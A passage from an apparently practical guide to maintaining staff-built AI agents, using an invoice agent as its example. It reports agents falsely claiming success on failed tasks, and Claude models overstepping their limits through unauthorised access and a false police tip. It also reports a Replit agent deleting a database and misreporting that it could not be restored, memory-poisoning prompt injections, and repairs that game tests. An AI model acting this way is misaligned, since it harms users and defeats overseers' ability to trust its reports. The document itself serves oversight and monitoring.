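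Advani examined 9,876 simulated customer service runs by eight model families. The agent falsely claimed success in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, but only 3% of failed telecom runs. The simulated telecom customer could check the result independently, which may explain the difference, though the tasks differed in other ways too. This finding is consistent with the advice to check the agent's work against the payment system and suppliers' statements.

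AI judges were poor at spotting the false claims. Advani scored them by AUROC, which here is the chance that a detector rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. None of the five judges scored above 0.65 under any of several kinds of instructions. They tended to believe confident closing messages, but false successes have those too. A simple program trained on word counts scored 0.83, and with the same number of flags it caught several times as many false successes as the best judge. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

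In a second set of runs, where agents worked with simulated email, payment and shopping apps, a program that used only the sequence of tool calls scored 0.95. The set contained only failed runs, so the program appears to have learned to tell false claims of success from failures the agent had admitted. That makes the result less useful to an owner, who already knows about the admitted failures and needs to find the false claims among the real successes.

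Word-count detectors also need many examples of failures to learn from. Advani had 616 false successes in the customer-service set. The accountant's weekly sample turns up about one error, so she would need almost 12 years to collect as many. Even if she checked all 400 drafts, she would need more than half a year, and a new model might then make different errors.

Simpler rules need no examples, but they can be worse than chance at detecting failures. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a monitor that stopped an agent after its second tool error, or when its answer contained a number that no tool had returned. The monitor took a few millionths of a second per run. In one comparison, it stopped the agent on 186 tasks. The agent got 100 of those tasks wrong when it ran without the monitor, whereas 186 tasks picked at random would have included about 130 wrong answers.

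Failure detectors are particularly weak at catching missing steps. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), many detectors look for runs with an unusual structure, such as an agent repeating the same steps, and an omission barely changes the structure. The paper's own detector compares each step with a reference built only from successful runs, which would suit an agent with few known failures. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes other detectors that combine timing, the order of steps and the data passed between them.

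For now, I would not let any of these detectors replace the weekly sample, but they could help choose extra invoices to check. A rule based on the firm's own business, such as one look-up per invoice, is likely to work better than a general one because the accountant knows what a correct run must contain.

### Noticing that a provider has changed the model

An outsider cannot inspect a provider's servers, but can send the same prompts at different times and compare the answers. This comparison is difficult because a model's answers vary even when nothing has changed. One solution is to score the answers on a fixed exam, but this needs many questions. A project called DailyBench tested five models this way four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

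Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole sets of answers without marking them right or wrong. The tester collects several answers to each prompt from the old and the new version and calculates

D = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)].

Here a and a′ are two old answers to the same prompt, b and b′ are two new ones, k is the number of positions at which two answers have the same token, and E is the average over all such pairs. If the model hasn't changed, old answers resemble new ones as much as they resemble each other, and D is close to zero. To find out how large D could be by chance, the tester mixes the old and new answers, splits them at random many times and recalculates D for each split.

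The test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time using 25 prompts and ten answers to each, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The alterations were watermarks and several kinds of quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save money. The test almost always detected when a provider had substituted a completely different model, but it detected swaps between some closely related Llama models only about three times in four. Running it weekly would produce two or three false alarms a year.

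Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, with a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published model. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses his role and says that Together did not see the results before publication.

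A more sensitive method uses the probabilities from which a model chooses each token. Some services return the highest of these with the answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the single letter "x" several times, asks for one token in reply each time, and averages the logarithms of the returned probabilities. It then compares these averages with those from an earlier period. In laboratory tests the method had an AUROC of about 0.92 and could detect a single step of extra training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year.

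They checked 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. They found none in the 19 OpenAI services they followed. Nobody confirmed the changes. Two providers replied that they could not share details, though one, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly. The main drawback is that only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return the probabilities.

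The same group's newer method needs only the text of the answers. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which two tokens are tied as the most likely to start the answer. At temperature zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it switches between the two. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, so that it gives only one of them.

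The tester first collects 50 answers to each of five such prompts, then three new answers per prompt at each check. Three matching answers to one prompt are weak evidence of a change, because an unchanged model would give the same token all three times in a quarter of checks. The probability of this happening by chance on all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand. In laboratory tests, the method scored an AUROC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best earlier text-only method scored 0.61 at the same price.

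In a trial on 53 services over 23 days, it found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of them, showing that the company had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a larger, entirely different one. A customer who didn't read the log would have noticed only that the answers were different.

This method needs a temperature of zero or close to it, which recent Claude models no longer accept. It also failed on two services that hide the model's reasoning, because the tester never sees the first token. The method could also miss a fault that affects only a small share of requests, as Anthropic's routing fault did in its first weeks in 2025, because few if any of the 15 answers would show it.

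Other tests are for customers who suspect a seller of cheating. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares a service with a genuine copy of the model on the tester's own computer, using prompts that the seller can't easily recognise as a test. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing to resellers and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" gave answers that differed measurably from OpenAI's. A pass does not prove that a service is genuine, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also estimates what share of requests a reseller sends to a different model, which matters if the reseller cheats only some of the time.

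The accountant cannot run most of these tests herself, because Copilot Studio doesn't let her send a bare "x" to the model. The IT department could run them through its own account with the provider, but the platform may be using a different version of the model. Her best substitute is to run the 20 stored invoices, which pass through the same platform and model as the real ones. This won't reveal very small changes, but she has little need to find those. A method that can detect a single step of extra training will also flag changes that make no difference to an invoice. If IT reports a change, she should run the full test set that day to see whether it has affected the agent's work.

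## Detecting a drift towards unsafe actions

The accountant's weekly sample measures how many drafts are wrong. It is much less useful for finding an action the agent should never take but takes once a month, such as emailing a stranger or opening a colleague's pay record, even though one such action can do more harm than a year of misread dates.

### How an acceptable agent becomes unsafe

Access often widens by accident. Suppose the invoice agent can search a shared folder of supplier documents. Someone tidying up merges that folder with a larger one that also holds letters about staff bonuses. The agent can now search those letters, although nobody has changed its settings.

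Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more serious cases of this mistake, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released versions. An office agent is far less likely to attack anything, but its owner can be just as wrong about which systems it can reach.

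A connector's maker can also change its tools, including the descriptions that an agent partly relies on to choose a tool. Suppose the payment connector's "create payment" action has always produced drafts, but after an update it immediately releases any payment under $500. The agent sends the same request as before, but small payments now leave the firm without review.

In September 2025, Koi Security reported a malicious change to an add-on that let AI agents send email through the mail service Postmark. The add-on had worked normally for 15 versions, but the next version secretly copied every message to an outside address.

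An agent's memory can pick up bad instructions by mistake or because someone plants them. The accountant might tell the agent to accept a 4% freight surcharge from one supplier, and the agent might remember this as a rule for all suppliers. Or a supplier's email might ask the agent to remember that the supplier's invoices are already approved. Either note could affect every later run.

Microsoft reported in February 2026 that 31 companies had put hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking the button also sent the user's assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts, so the figure does not show how often they worked.

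A new model may act without asking the user where the old one would have asked, like the one that began emailing suppliers about missing order numbers. In Toloka's tests, GPT-5.6 also tended to do more than the task required. Asking the new model how it will behave is little help, since Kang and colleagues found that models broke rules they had promised to follow.

Finally, people may approve the agent's work without reading it. Narayanan and Nagaraj rate agents' autonomy from 1, where a person must approve every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. The invoice agent's payments are officially at 1. If the reviewer selects all 80 of the day's drafts and clicks "approve" without reading them, the payments are in practice at 5, though no setting has changed.

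Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its programming tool, Claude Code, let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. However, experienced users also interrupted the tool more often, so many had probably switched from approving each step to watching the work as a whole, which a reviewer who approves 80 drafts at once cannot do.

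### Why a sample misses rare harm

Suppose the accountant reads the complete logs of 300 runs and finds no unsafe action. If the true rate of unsafe actions is p, the chance that n runs contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, 300 runs with no unsafe actions put the 95% upper limit on the rate of unsafe actions at about 1%. At 400 runs a week, a 1% rate would still mean an average of four unsafe actions a week. Ruling out lower rates requires checking far more runs.

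| Rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time at 20 checks a week | Time if someone checks every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15 weeks | Less than a week |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Nearly 3 years | 7.5 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | About 29 years | 75 weeks |

The rule also depends on assumptions that are easily broken. The runs must be a random sample of the agent's work, and one run's outcome must not affect another's. A batch of 300 similar invoices from the same afternoon provides much weaker evidence than 300 spread over a quarter. The rate must also stay constant, so the count restarts from zero after a model change. A planted instruction breaks this assumption completely, because it takes effect when somebody sends it rather than at a constant rate.

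The person checking must also be able to see the unsafe action. Someone who reads only the agent's payment drafts cannot tell whether it has sent unwanted emails, however many drafts they read.

Even when every assumption holds, the limit is an average over all invoices, so the record could stay clean even if the agent mishandled every invoice from one small supplier.

### How long Anthropic took to find its own incidents

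Even companies that build the models can be slow to notice rare unsafe actions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unsafe action. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in their own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the four break-ins.

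On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It came to a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia that included a police tip form. The model wrote that it had seen someone matching the description near the street named on the page, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The page gave no description of the killer. The model's instructions banned purchases, logins, new accounts, the entry of personal data and destructive submissions, but did not forbid submitting a form.

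CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the model's tip on 7 October. The model had sent it 81 days earlier. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip until then. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

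The 81 days include the time Anthropic took to report the tip after finding it, so detection itself probably took less time. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports that Anthropic found the October cases through a review of model activity it had begun in July. In the meantime, only a spam check on the receiving website, which Anthropic did not control, kept the tip from investigators.

One of the break-ins happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) had found the other three. That search relied on an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic found the set while preparing records for METR, an outside evaluator.

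Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged the 9.2 million (about 2%) that showed simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

If each of the first three incidents was in one transcript, a random sample of 1,000 from the original 141,000 would have had about a 2% chance of including any of them. The two-stage approach also works on a small scale. The accountant could have a script search all 400 weekly logs for email addresses outside the firm, then read only the runs where the agent wrote to one. But she would need to keep the logs, because a firm that deletes them after 90 days could not have found a January incident in August.

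The number of incidents doesn't indicate how often an invoice agent would misbehave, because Anthropic runs far more tests than an office runs agents, and its researchers deliberately put models in difficult situations. The delays are more informative, because Anthropic took months to find the incidents even with specialist staff and its own models to search with.

### Checks that suit rare harm

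Some checks examine every action or prevent the harmful ones, so they don't rely on a sample.

| Check | What it would have caught | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Limits enforced outside the model | Emails to suppliers; the false murder tip, if the test had blocked form submissions | Wrong actions within the limits, such as paying the wrong regular supplier |
| Alert on any action or data source the agent has never used before | The first email to a supplier; the first bonus letter the agent opened | Familiar actions with wrong details |
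| Comparison of granted and used permissions | The unused permission to send email; access to the bonus letters | Misuse of a permission the agent needs |
| Decoy cases | A remembered rule that some invoices are already approved; a reviewer who approves without reading | Situations nobody thought to plant |
| Careful review of every irreversible action | A payment to a fraudulent new bank account | Anything the reviewer fails to notice |

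Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic responded to the October cases by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these". This limit is outside the model, so it holds whatever the model decides. An instruction like "never email suppliers" is weaker because the model has to understand and follow it. A list of forbidden actions can also omit something that should be forbidden, as the Philadelphia instructions did. A list of permitted actions is safer because it excludes even actions nobody thought of.

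For the invoice agent, IT could set the payment system to reject any draft above $20,000 and stop accepting drafts once the day's total reaches $150,000. The system could also accept only bank accounts that a second person has confirmed with the supplier. If somebody had updated the confirmed list, that rule would also help against ordinary decay by rejecting payments to an account the supplier has since closed. The mail system could block the agent from writing to anyone outside the firm, and the purchasing system could give the agent read-only access.

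These limits work best if the agent has its own account. If it uses the accountant's login, a block on outside email would also stop her from emailing suppliers.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a more elaborate limit that the company built for its tests. A classifier, which is a program that sorts actions into allowed and suspicious, checks for unexpected internet access and for models aggressively probing or trying to escape the test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A classifier can misjudge an action it hasn't seen before, so an ordinary firm should use a fixed rule wherever one will do.

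An alert for actions an agent hasn't taken before needs only a short list of its usual ones. In a normal week, the invoice agent reads messages, opens attachments, searches for and opens orders, and creates drafts. IT can take this list from the first two months of logs and set an alert for everything else, including any new folder or outside recipient. The list should contain types of action, not individual suppliers, or every new supplier will trigger an alert. Somebody has to investigate each alert before adding the action to the list, because the action won't trigger another alert once it's listed.

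The Postmark add-on shows why such an alert should use the mail service's log rather than the agent's own. The agent's log would have recorded an ordinary email each time, because the add-on inserted the extra recipient afterwards. An alert on new recipients in the mail service's log could have caught the first copied message, if that log included hidden recipients.

Each quarter, the accountant compares what the agent's account may do with what the log shows it has done, which takes perhaps an hour. If the mailbox connector can read, send and delete messages but the agent has only ever read them, she asks IT to remove the other two permissions. She should first check whether the agent needs any unused permissions for rare jobs, such as closing the accounts at year-end. The best time to do this is before a model change, because a new model may use a permission that the old one did not use.

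A decoy tests one dangerous situation directly. Once a month the accountant could send the live agent an invoice from an invented supplier, with a note claiming the firm has already approved it. The agent should flag the invoice. If it drafts a payment instead, the reviewer should reject it, and the payment system must be set to refuse the invented supplier's account in case the reviewer misses it. She could also place a file of made-up salaries where the agent has no reason to look, and set an alert for when the agent opens it. Decoys are better at exposing a broken defence than at proving that a defence works, because an agent that passes all twelve invoice tests in a year could still fail on as many as 22% of such invoices.

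Reviewing irreversible actions works only if there are few of them. At three minutes each, carefully reviewing all 400 payments would take 20 hours a week, and a busy reviewer would soon start to skim. The firm can usually recover an overpayment to a regular supplier by deducting it from the next invoice, but it may never recover a payment to a new bank account. If 15 payments a week go to new or changed accounts, a second person could check them all thoroughly in 45 minutes. The approval step should be in the payment system or at the bank, because if it depended on the connector, the update that releases payments under $500 could remove it.

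### Automated drift detectors

Several research projects aim to detect drift without hand-written limits. Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, describes a detector for AI programming assistants that needs no access to the model's inner workings. It uses 25 example sentences that describe good working habits and 35 that describe bad ones, such as assuming that a program works without testing it. Software converts these sentences and each new message from the user into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then calculates

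drift score = average similarity to the three closest good examples − average similarity to the three closest bad examples.

The averages give some examples more weight than others. If the score is too low, or the message closely resembles a single bad example, the detector adds a warning to the text the assistant receives.

Wang reports that the detector reached an AUROC of 0.92 on 100 hand-written prompts, up from 0.84 before the last improvement. For that improvement, Wang reworded ten of the prompts the detector had got wrong as new bad examples, then tested it on the same 100 prompts again. Wang acknowledges that the 0.92 therefore does not show how well the detector would work on new prompts. The abstract also gives 0.83 for messages from real sessions, but in the section on that test Wang writes that the results will follow later.

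At its best setting, the detector classified 84% of the hand-written prompts correctly. If it were also 84% accurate on both the safe and unsafe runs of the invoice agent, and one of the week's 400 runs were unsafe, it would raise about 64 false alarms and have an 84% chance of catching the unsafe run.

A more basic limitation for this job is that the detector scores the user's messages, not the agent's actions. The invoice agent receives the same kinds of email before and after a model change, so the detector's scores would not change when the agent started writing to suppliers.

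Wang also tested whether the warnings improve behaviour, using 20 risky prompts and six models from five companies. Each model answered every prompt with and without the warning, and a seventh model scored the answers from 0 to 1.

| Behaviour | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before acting | 0.797 | 0.800 |
| Refuses destructive actions | 0.848 | 0.822 |
| Refuses to store passwords in code | 0.875 | 0.868 |
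| Refuses to invent past agreements | 0.800 | 0.871 |

Only the last change was statistically significant, and it would not be after a standard correction for testing four behaviours. The small decline in refusing destructive actions could be due to chance, but Wang plausibly suggests that the warning may prime the model to take the destructive action by quoting the bad example it matched. For an agent that handles payments, a detector that stops the run and alerts a person would be safer than one that advises the model.

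Narayanan and Nagaraj propose monitoring the agent's written reasoning instead. This could reveal a change that doesn't show in the drafts, such as an agent that still approves the right invoices but now does so because it trusts the sender. Their evidence comes from artificial data, and many platforms don't give customers the model's full reasoning. For now, an alert on first use suits most offices better because it needs only a log of actions, and a person can see at once why it fired.

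### Undoing what the agent did

Once the accountant finds an unsafe action, she should disconnect the agent from the payment system and the mailbox, save the logs, and find out what else it did. Restarting the agent is not enough. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three situations that need different repairs.

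If a chance error led the agent to read things it shouldn't have but not to change anything, it can usually restart from a point before the error. If the cause is still there, such as a planted instruction in an email, the agent will probably read it and go wrong again. Their system therefore gives the restarted agent a record of what happened. It is simpler for the accountant to remove the email from the mailbox and delete any memory the agent formed from it. If the agent has changed something in another system, restarting the agent doesn't undo the change, and someone has to repair it.

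El Hamraoui and colleagues trained a small language model to do the investigation. Starting from the step where drift seems to have begun, it works backwards through the log and checks whether each step served the original task. For each step that did not, it lists every completed change and uses the affected application's documentation to assess whether the change is reversible. It stops after several acceptable steps in a row. It then returns the agent to an earlier point or passes the case, along with a report, to a person.

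They tested the system on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday applications, and report that the small model generally made the right decision when told where drift was suspected to have begun. Another detector has to supply that starting point, which is a significant condition. The method also assumes that every step after the drift starts is off course, although the paper notes that a real agent may go back and forth. The system passes every case with a completed change to a person rather than undoing the change itself, even if it is reversible. The paper leaves automatic repair to future work.

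That is a sensible rule for an ordinary firm, and the accountant can carry out the same investigation by hand. Her list of changes might look like this:

| What the agent did | How to repair it |
|---|---|
| Drafted a payment | Delete the draft |
| Released a payment to a regular supplier | Ask for a refund or deduct it from the next invoice |
| Released a payment to an unknown account | Call the bank immediately; the money may be lost |
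| Sent an email outside the firm | Write to the recipient; nobody can reliably recall the original |
| Saved a wrong rule in its memory | Delete the rule and recheck every invoice it could have affected |

The amount of work in the last repair depends on the logs. If the agent saved a wrong rule three weeks ago, it has processed about 1,200 invoices since then. If the log shows that it applied the rule only to one supplier, which sends four invoices a week, the accountant needs to recheck only 12 of them.

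She should not rely on the agent to tell her which actions can be undone. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the software company Replit. The agent deleted the application's live database despite instructions to change nothing, then told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore it. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

The damage may also have spread to other agents. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose recording which agents use the output of which others, so that a failure in one automatically blocks every agent that depends on it. In their simulation of 17 agents, one failure blocked six others and left ten running. A firm with a few agents can keep this record by adding a column to its register. If a colleague's agent uses the payment drafts to forecast the firm's cash, for example, the accountant would know to warn that colleague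 before anyone uses the next forecast.

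## Setting the maintenance budget and retiring agents

The samples, tests and permission checks for the invoice agent take about 150 hours a year. A firm that did the same for 200 agents would need 30,000 hours a year, or about 18 full-time posts. Most agents can do much less harm than one that drafts payments, so they need much less attention.

### Three tiers of effort

In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, gave its examiners a framework for assessing banks' AI agents. OCC (2026) suggests classifying an agent by the consequences of a failure, how much authority it has and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced it is. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write internal drafts.

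The same principle works outside banking. Kotnala expects companies to end up with a mix of personal, team and enterprise agents, but leaves open when a personal tool becomes a company asset. The tiers below are based on what the agent can do and who relies on it. If these two tests give different tiers, the agent belongs in the higher one.

| | Personal | Team | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can do | Read what its maker can read and write drafts for her | Change shared records or message colleagues | Move money, write to outsiders, or influence decisions about someone's job, credit or health |
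| Who relies on it | Its maker | Colleagues, who could manage without it for a week | Customers, suppliers, or a process that cannot stop for a day |
| Register | Owner, purpose, model and connectors | The full entry, with a deputy | The full entry, plus a spending limit, who can open the log, and how to do the work by hand |
| Tests | Five to ten familiar cases after a model change | 40 stored cases before a model change | 200 ordinary and 30 special cases before a model change, with written thresholds |
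| Monitoring | The maker reads the output anyway | 15 results a month and a count of corrections | 20 results a week, limits outside the model, alerts on new actions, monthly decoys |
| Hours a year | 1 | 20 | 150 |

An agent that summarises the accountant's own meetings is personal. The onboarding agent Kotnala describes, which helps new employees find information and raises their setup tickets, would be a team agent. The invoice agent is critical even though a person approves every payment, because reviewers get tired and the firm may never recover money sent to the wrong account.

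Makers have a reason to choose too low a tier, since the critical tier comes with 150 hours of work. Someone else should therefore confirm the choice and review it whenever the agent gets a new connector, a new group of users or a new purpose.

### An illustrative budget

Suppose the firm has 150 personal agents, 40 team agents and 10 critical ones. The hours per agent are assumptions, which a firm should replace with its own records after a few months. The yearly total is

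150 × 1 + 40 × 20 + 10 × 150 = 2,450 hours,

or about one and a half full-time posts at 1,650 working hours each. The personal agents make up three-quarters of the register but take only 6% of the time, while the ten critical agents take 61%.

Part of this work depends on how often the models change. If each change takes half an hour of work per personal agent, 8 hours per team agent and 40 hours per critical agent, one change a year accounts for 795 of the 2,450 hours. A second change each year would add another 795.

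| Situation | Hours a year | Full-time posts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2,450 | 1.5 |
| Models change twice a year | 3,245 | 2.0 |
| The firm retires a fifth of the agents in every tier | 1,960 | 1.2 |
| Both | 2,596 | 1.6 |
| The firm retires 40 personal agents and no others | 2,410 | 1.5 |

Two model changes a year is a realistic assumption, since Microsoft moved its declarative agents to new models twice in early 2026. Using several models also creates more deadlines. Anthropic lists five versions of Claude Opus with earliest possible retirement dates in February, April, May, July and September 2027. A firm with agents on all five could face five deadlines in eight months. If it moved them all to the newest version, it could test them in one round.

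Retiring 40 personal agents saves almost no maintenance time, but it is still worth doing because unused agents keep their access. A manager who wants to cut the budget has to look for savings in the team and critical agents.

The total depends most on how agents are assigned to tiers. If ten of the 40 team agents turn out to be critical, the firm needs another 1,300 hours, which is more than a second model change would add.

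Even an hour per agent each year is too much for some companies. Kotnala reports that the consultancy McKinsey has 25,000 agents. Maintaining them at that rate would take 15 people. A company of that size could make personal agents expire after six months unless their makers renew them.

The budget also leaves out usage fees. According to Kotnala, vendors are moving from fixed subscriptions to charges based on use. She says it is "not uncommon" to hear of employees accidentally running up bills of hundreds of thousands or even millions, but she names no cases. A monthly spending limit for each agent prevents this and can also reveal an agent that has started to repeat itself.

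### What the invoice agent costs and saves

The accountant's 150 hours could break down as follows.

| Work | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Checking 20 invoices a week | 52 |
| One model change, including repairs and repeat tests | 40 |
| Repairing connectors and updating supplier data | 26 |
| Investigating about four false alarms | 20 |
| Monthly decoy invoices | 6 |
| Reviews of permissions and the register | 6 |

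Suppose an employee needs six minutes to process an invoice by hand. At 400 invoices a week, that is 2,080 hours a year. With the agent, a reviewer spends one minute on each draft (347 hours a year) and six minutes redoing each of the 20 bad drafts a week (104 hours a year). The agent therefore saves 1,629 hours a year before maintenance and 1,479 after. Maintenance takes about 9% of the time the agent frees, compared with about an eighth for the invoicing firm's software robot.

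Review takes more time than maintenance in this example, and review time is the figure to track. If the reviewer spends three minutes on each draft instead of one, the net saving falls to 786 hours. A firm that plans on one-minute reviews also accepts that the reviewer will miss more errors.

The saving also depends on volume, since most of the 150 hours of upkeep are the same however many invoices arrive. With one-minute reviews, the agent saves 4.7 minutes per invoice, so it has to process about 1,900 a year, or 37 a week, to save as much time as its upkeep takes. With three-minute reviews, it has to process 64 a week. An agent that handles fewer invoices could need a smaller weekly sample, so the real break-even point is probably somewhat lower.

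### Who should do the work

The maker, a central team and the platform's vendor can each do part of the maintenance.

| | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Knows what a correct result looks like and notices odd ones | Has another job, may leave, and checks her own work |
| Central team | Can follow model dates, run tests for many agents and control access | Doesn't know the suppliers, and can become a bottleneck |
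| Platform vendor | Can repair a connector once for every customer | Cannot judge whether a payment is right, and often causes the change |

Kotnala finds that upkeep is manageable when one to three people build and use an agent themselves, but that maintaining agents becomes somebody's job once a team has more than three or four people. This is one consultant's impression, but it is plausible because a sole user notices a bad result at once, while a colleague may assume the maker has already seen it.

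The accountant's 150 hours are about 9% of her working year. Unless her manager reduces her other work, she will probably drop the weekly sample first, because nothing visibly breaks when she skips it.

Central teams can be overwhelmed too. Kotnala says most IT teams she sees have restricted or stopped agent building to catch up on the agents that already exist. That gives them time to complete the register, but it may push employees towards free accounts that the firm cannot see.

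One sensible way to divide the work is for each maker to define the right outcomes and check the samples, and for a central team to handle model changes for team and critical agents. In the example budget, the central team's share is 720 hours, a little less than half a post. For critical agents, someone from the central team should also check some of the accountant's samples, since she may miss the same mistakes when checking that she missed when writing the instructions. The vendor should repair its own connectors and announce its changes, but the firm still has to test the result.

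### How much AI can maintain by itself

Current AI models write and repair software well, and rewording a page of instructions or reconnecting a renamed field is easy by comparison. Noticing that a repair is wrong is harder. There is little direct evidence on employee-built agents, but several results from 2026 are relevant.

Migration tools still leave gaps. Microsoft's preview tool, for example, omits knowledge sources. A capable AI agent with access to both versions might fill these gaps, but it would need accurate information about the platform. Even OpenAI's own documentation chatbot lacked this when the help bot's owner asked it for advice.

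Research on repair is also cautious. The recovery system that El Hamraoui and colleagues built leaves a person to deal with changes already completed in other systems.

The results on AI checkers are mixed. A checker can work well if someone makes sure that it sees the whole run, as in Mohammadi's refund experiment, and that its verdict has an effect, unlike the AI grader's scores at the Singapore coffee brand.

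An AI system that repairs an agent until it passes the tests may exploit a gap in them. The accountant's contract requires the agent to flag every price difference above 2%, but sets no limit on false flags. A repair that flags all 400 invoices would meet the rule without helping the reviewer find the real differences. Likewise, if a run fails because the agent cannot open a folder, the quickest repair is to give it wider access, but the agent can then read files it should never see.

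For a critical agent, the AI system should therefore work on a copy and have no access to the cases held back for the final test. A person who knows the task should read each proposed change, and only a person should be able to change the contract, the connectors or the credentials. For a personal agent that can only read and draft, the maker could reasonably let AI make repairs without approval.

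This arrangement would save a lot of time, though less than full automation would. Model changes, repairs and false alarms take 86 of the invoice agent's 150 hours. If AI did that work and people took a fifth of the time to check it, the total would fall to about 81 hours. Most of the remaining time goes on the weekly sample, which the firm needs even more if AI is changing the agent. The OCC wrote its framework in a similar way. AI helped to prepare the text, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

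### Legal and supervisory duties

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that analyse CVs, evaluate school exams or assess loan applications (Euronews, 2025). An employee could build an agent for any of these tasks in an afternoon.

Article 26 of the Act covers deployers, the organisations that use such systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must:

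- follow the provider's instructions for use, and make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
- monitor the system, and if it may present a risk as the Act defines it, suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities
- report serious incidents immediately
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise
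- inform workers and their representatives before using the system on them, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them

Six months may be too short for finding rare harm, since Anthropic took longer than that to discover one of its models' break-ins.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include the three examples above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A system in use before its start date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amended article does not specify whether a new foundation model counts as a significant change. A firm with a CV-ranking agent should plan for the possibility that it does,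 because the agent will probably get a new model within about a year.

A firm that builds its own high-risk agent may also count as its provider, which brings further duties. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* includes any organisation that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name. Such a firm would have to write the agent's instructions for use itself, since no outside company will have done so. The "purpose and limits" field in the register would supply only part of them.

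US bank supervisors have taken a looser approach. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in April, replaced guidance from 2011. It covers models that use statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates, and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies recommend an inventory, testing before first use and continued monitoring, with more effort for models that matter more to the business. Much as with the personal tier, it may be enough to identify an immaterial model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

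The guidance excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software, so many staff-built tools and most software robots fall outside it. JPMorgan's spreadsheets would probably still be covered, because they estimated possible losses with a statistical model. The agencies also excluded generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, but said a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for them. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promised a request for information on banks' use of AI.

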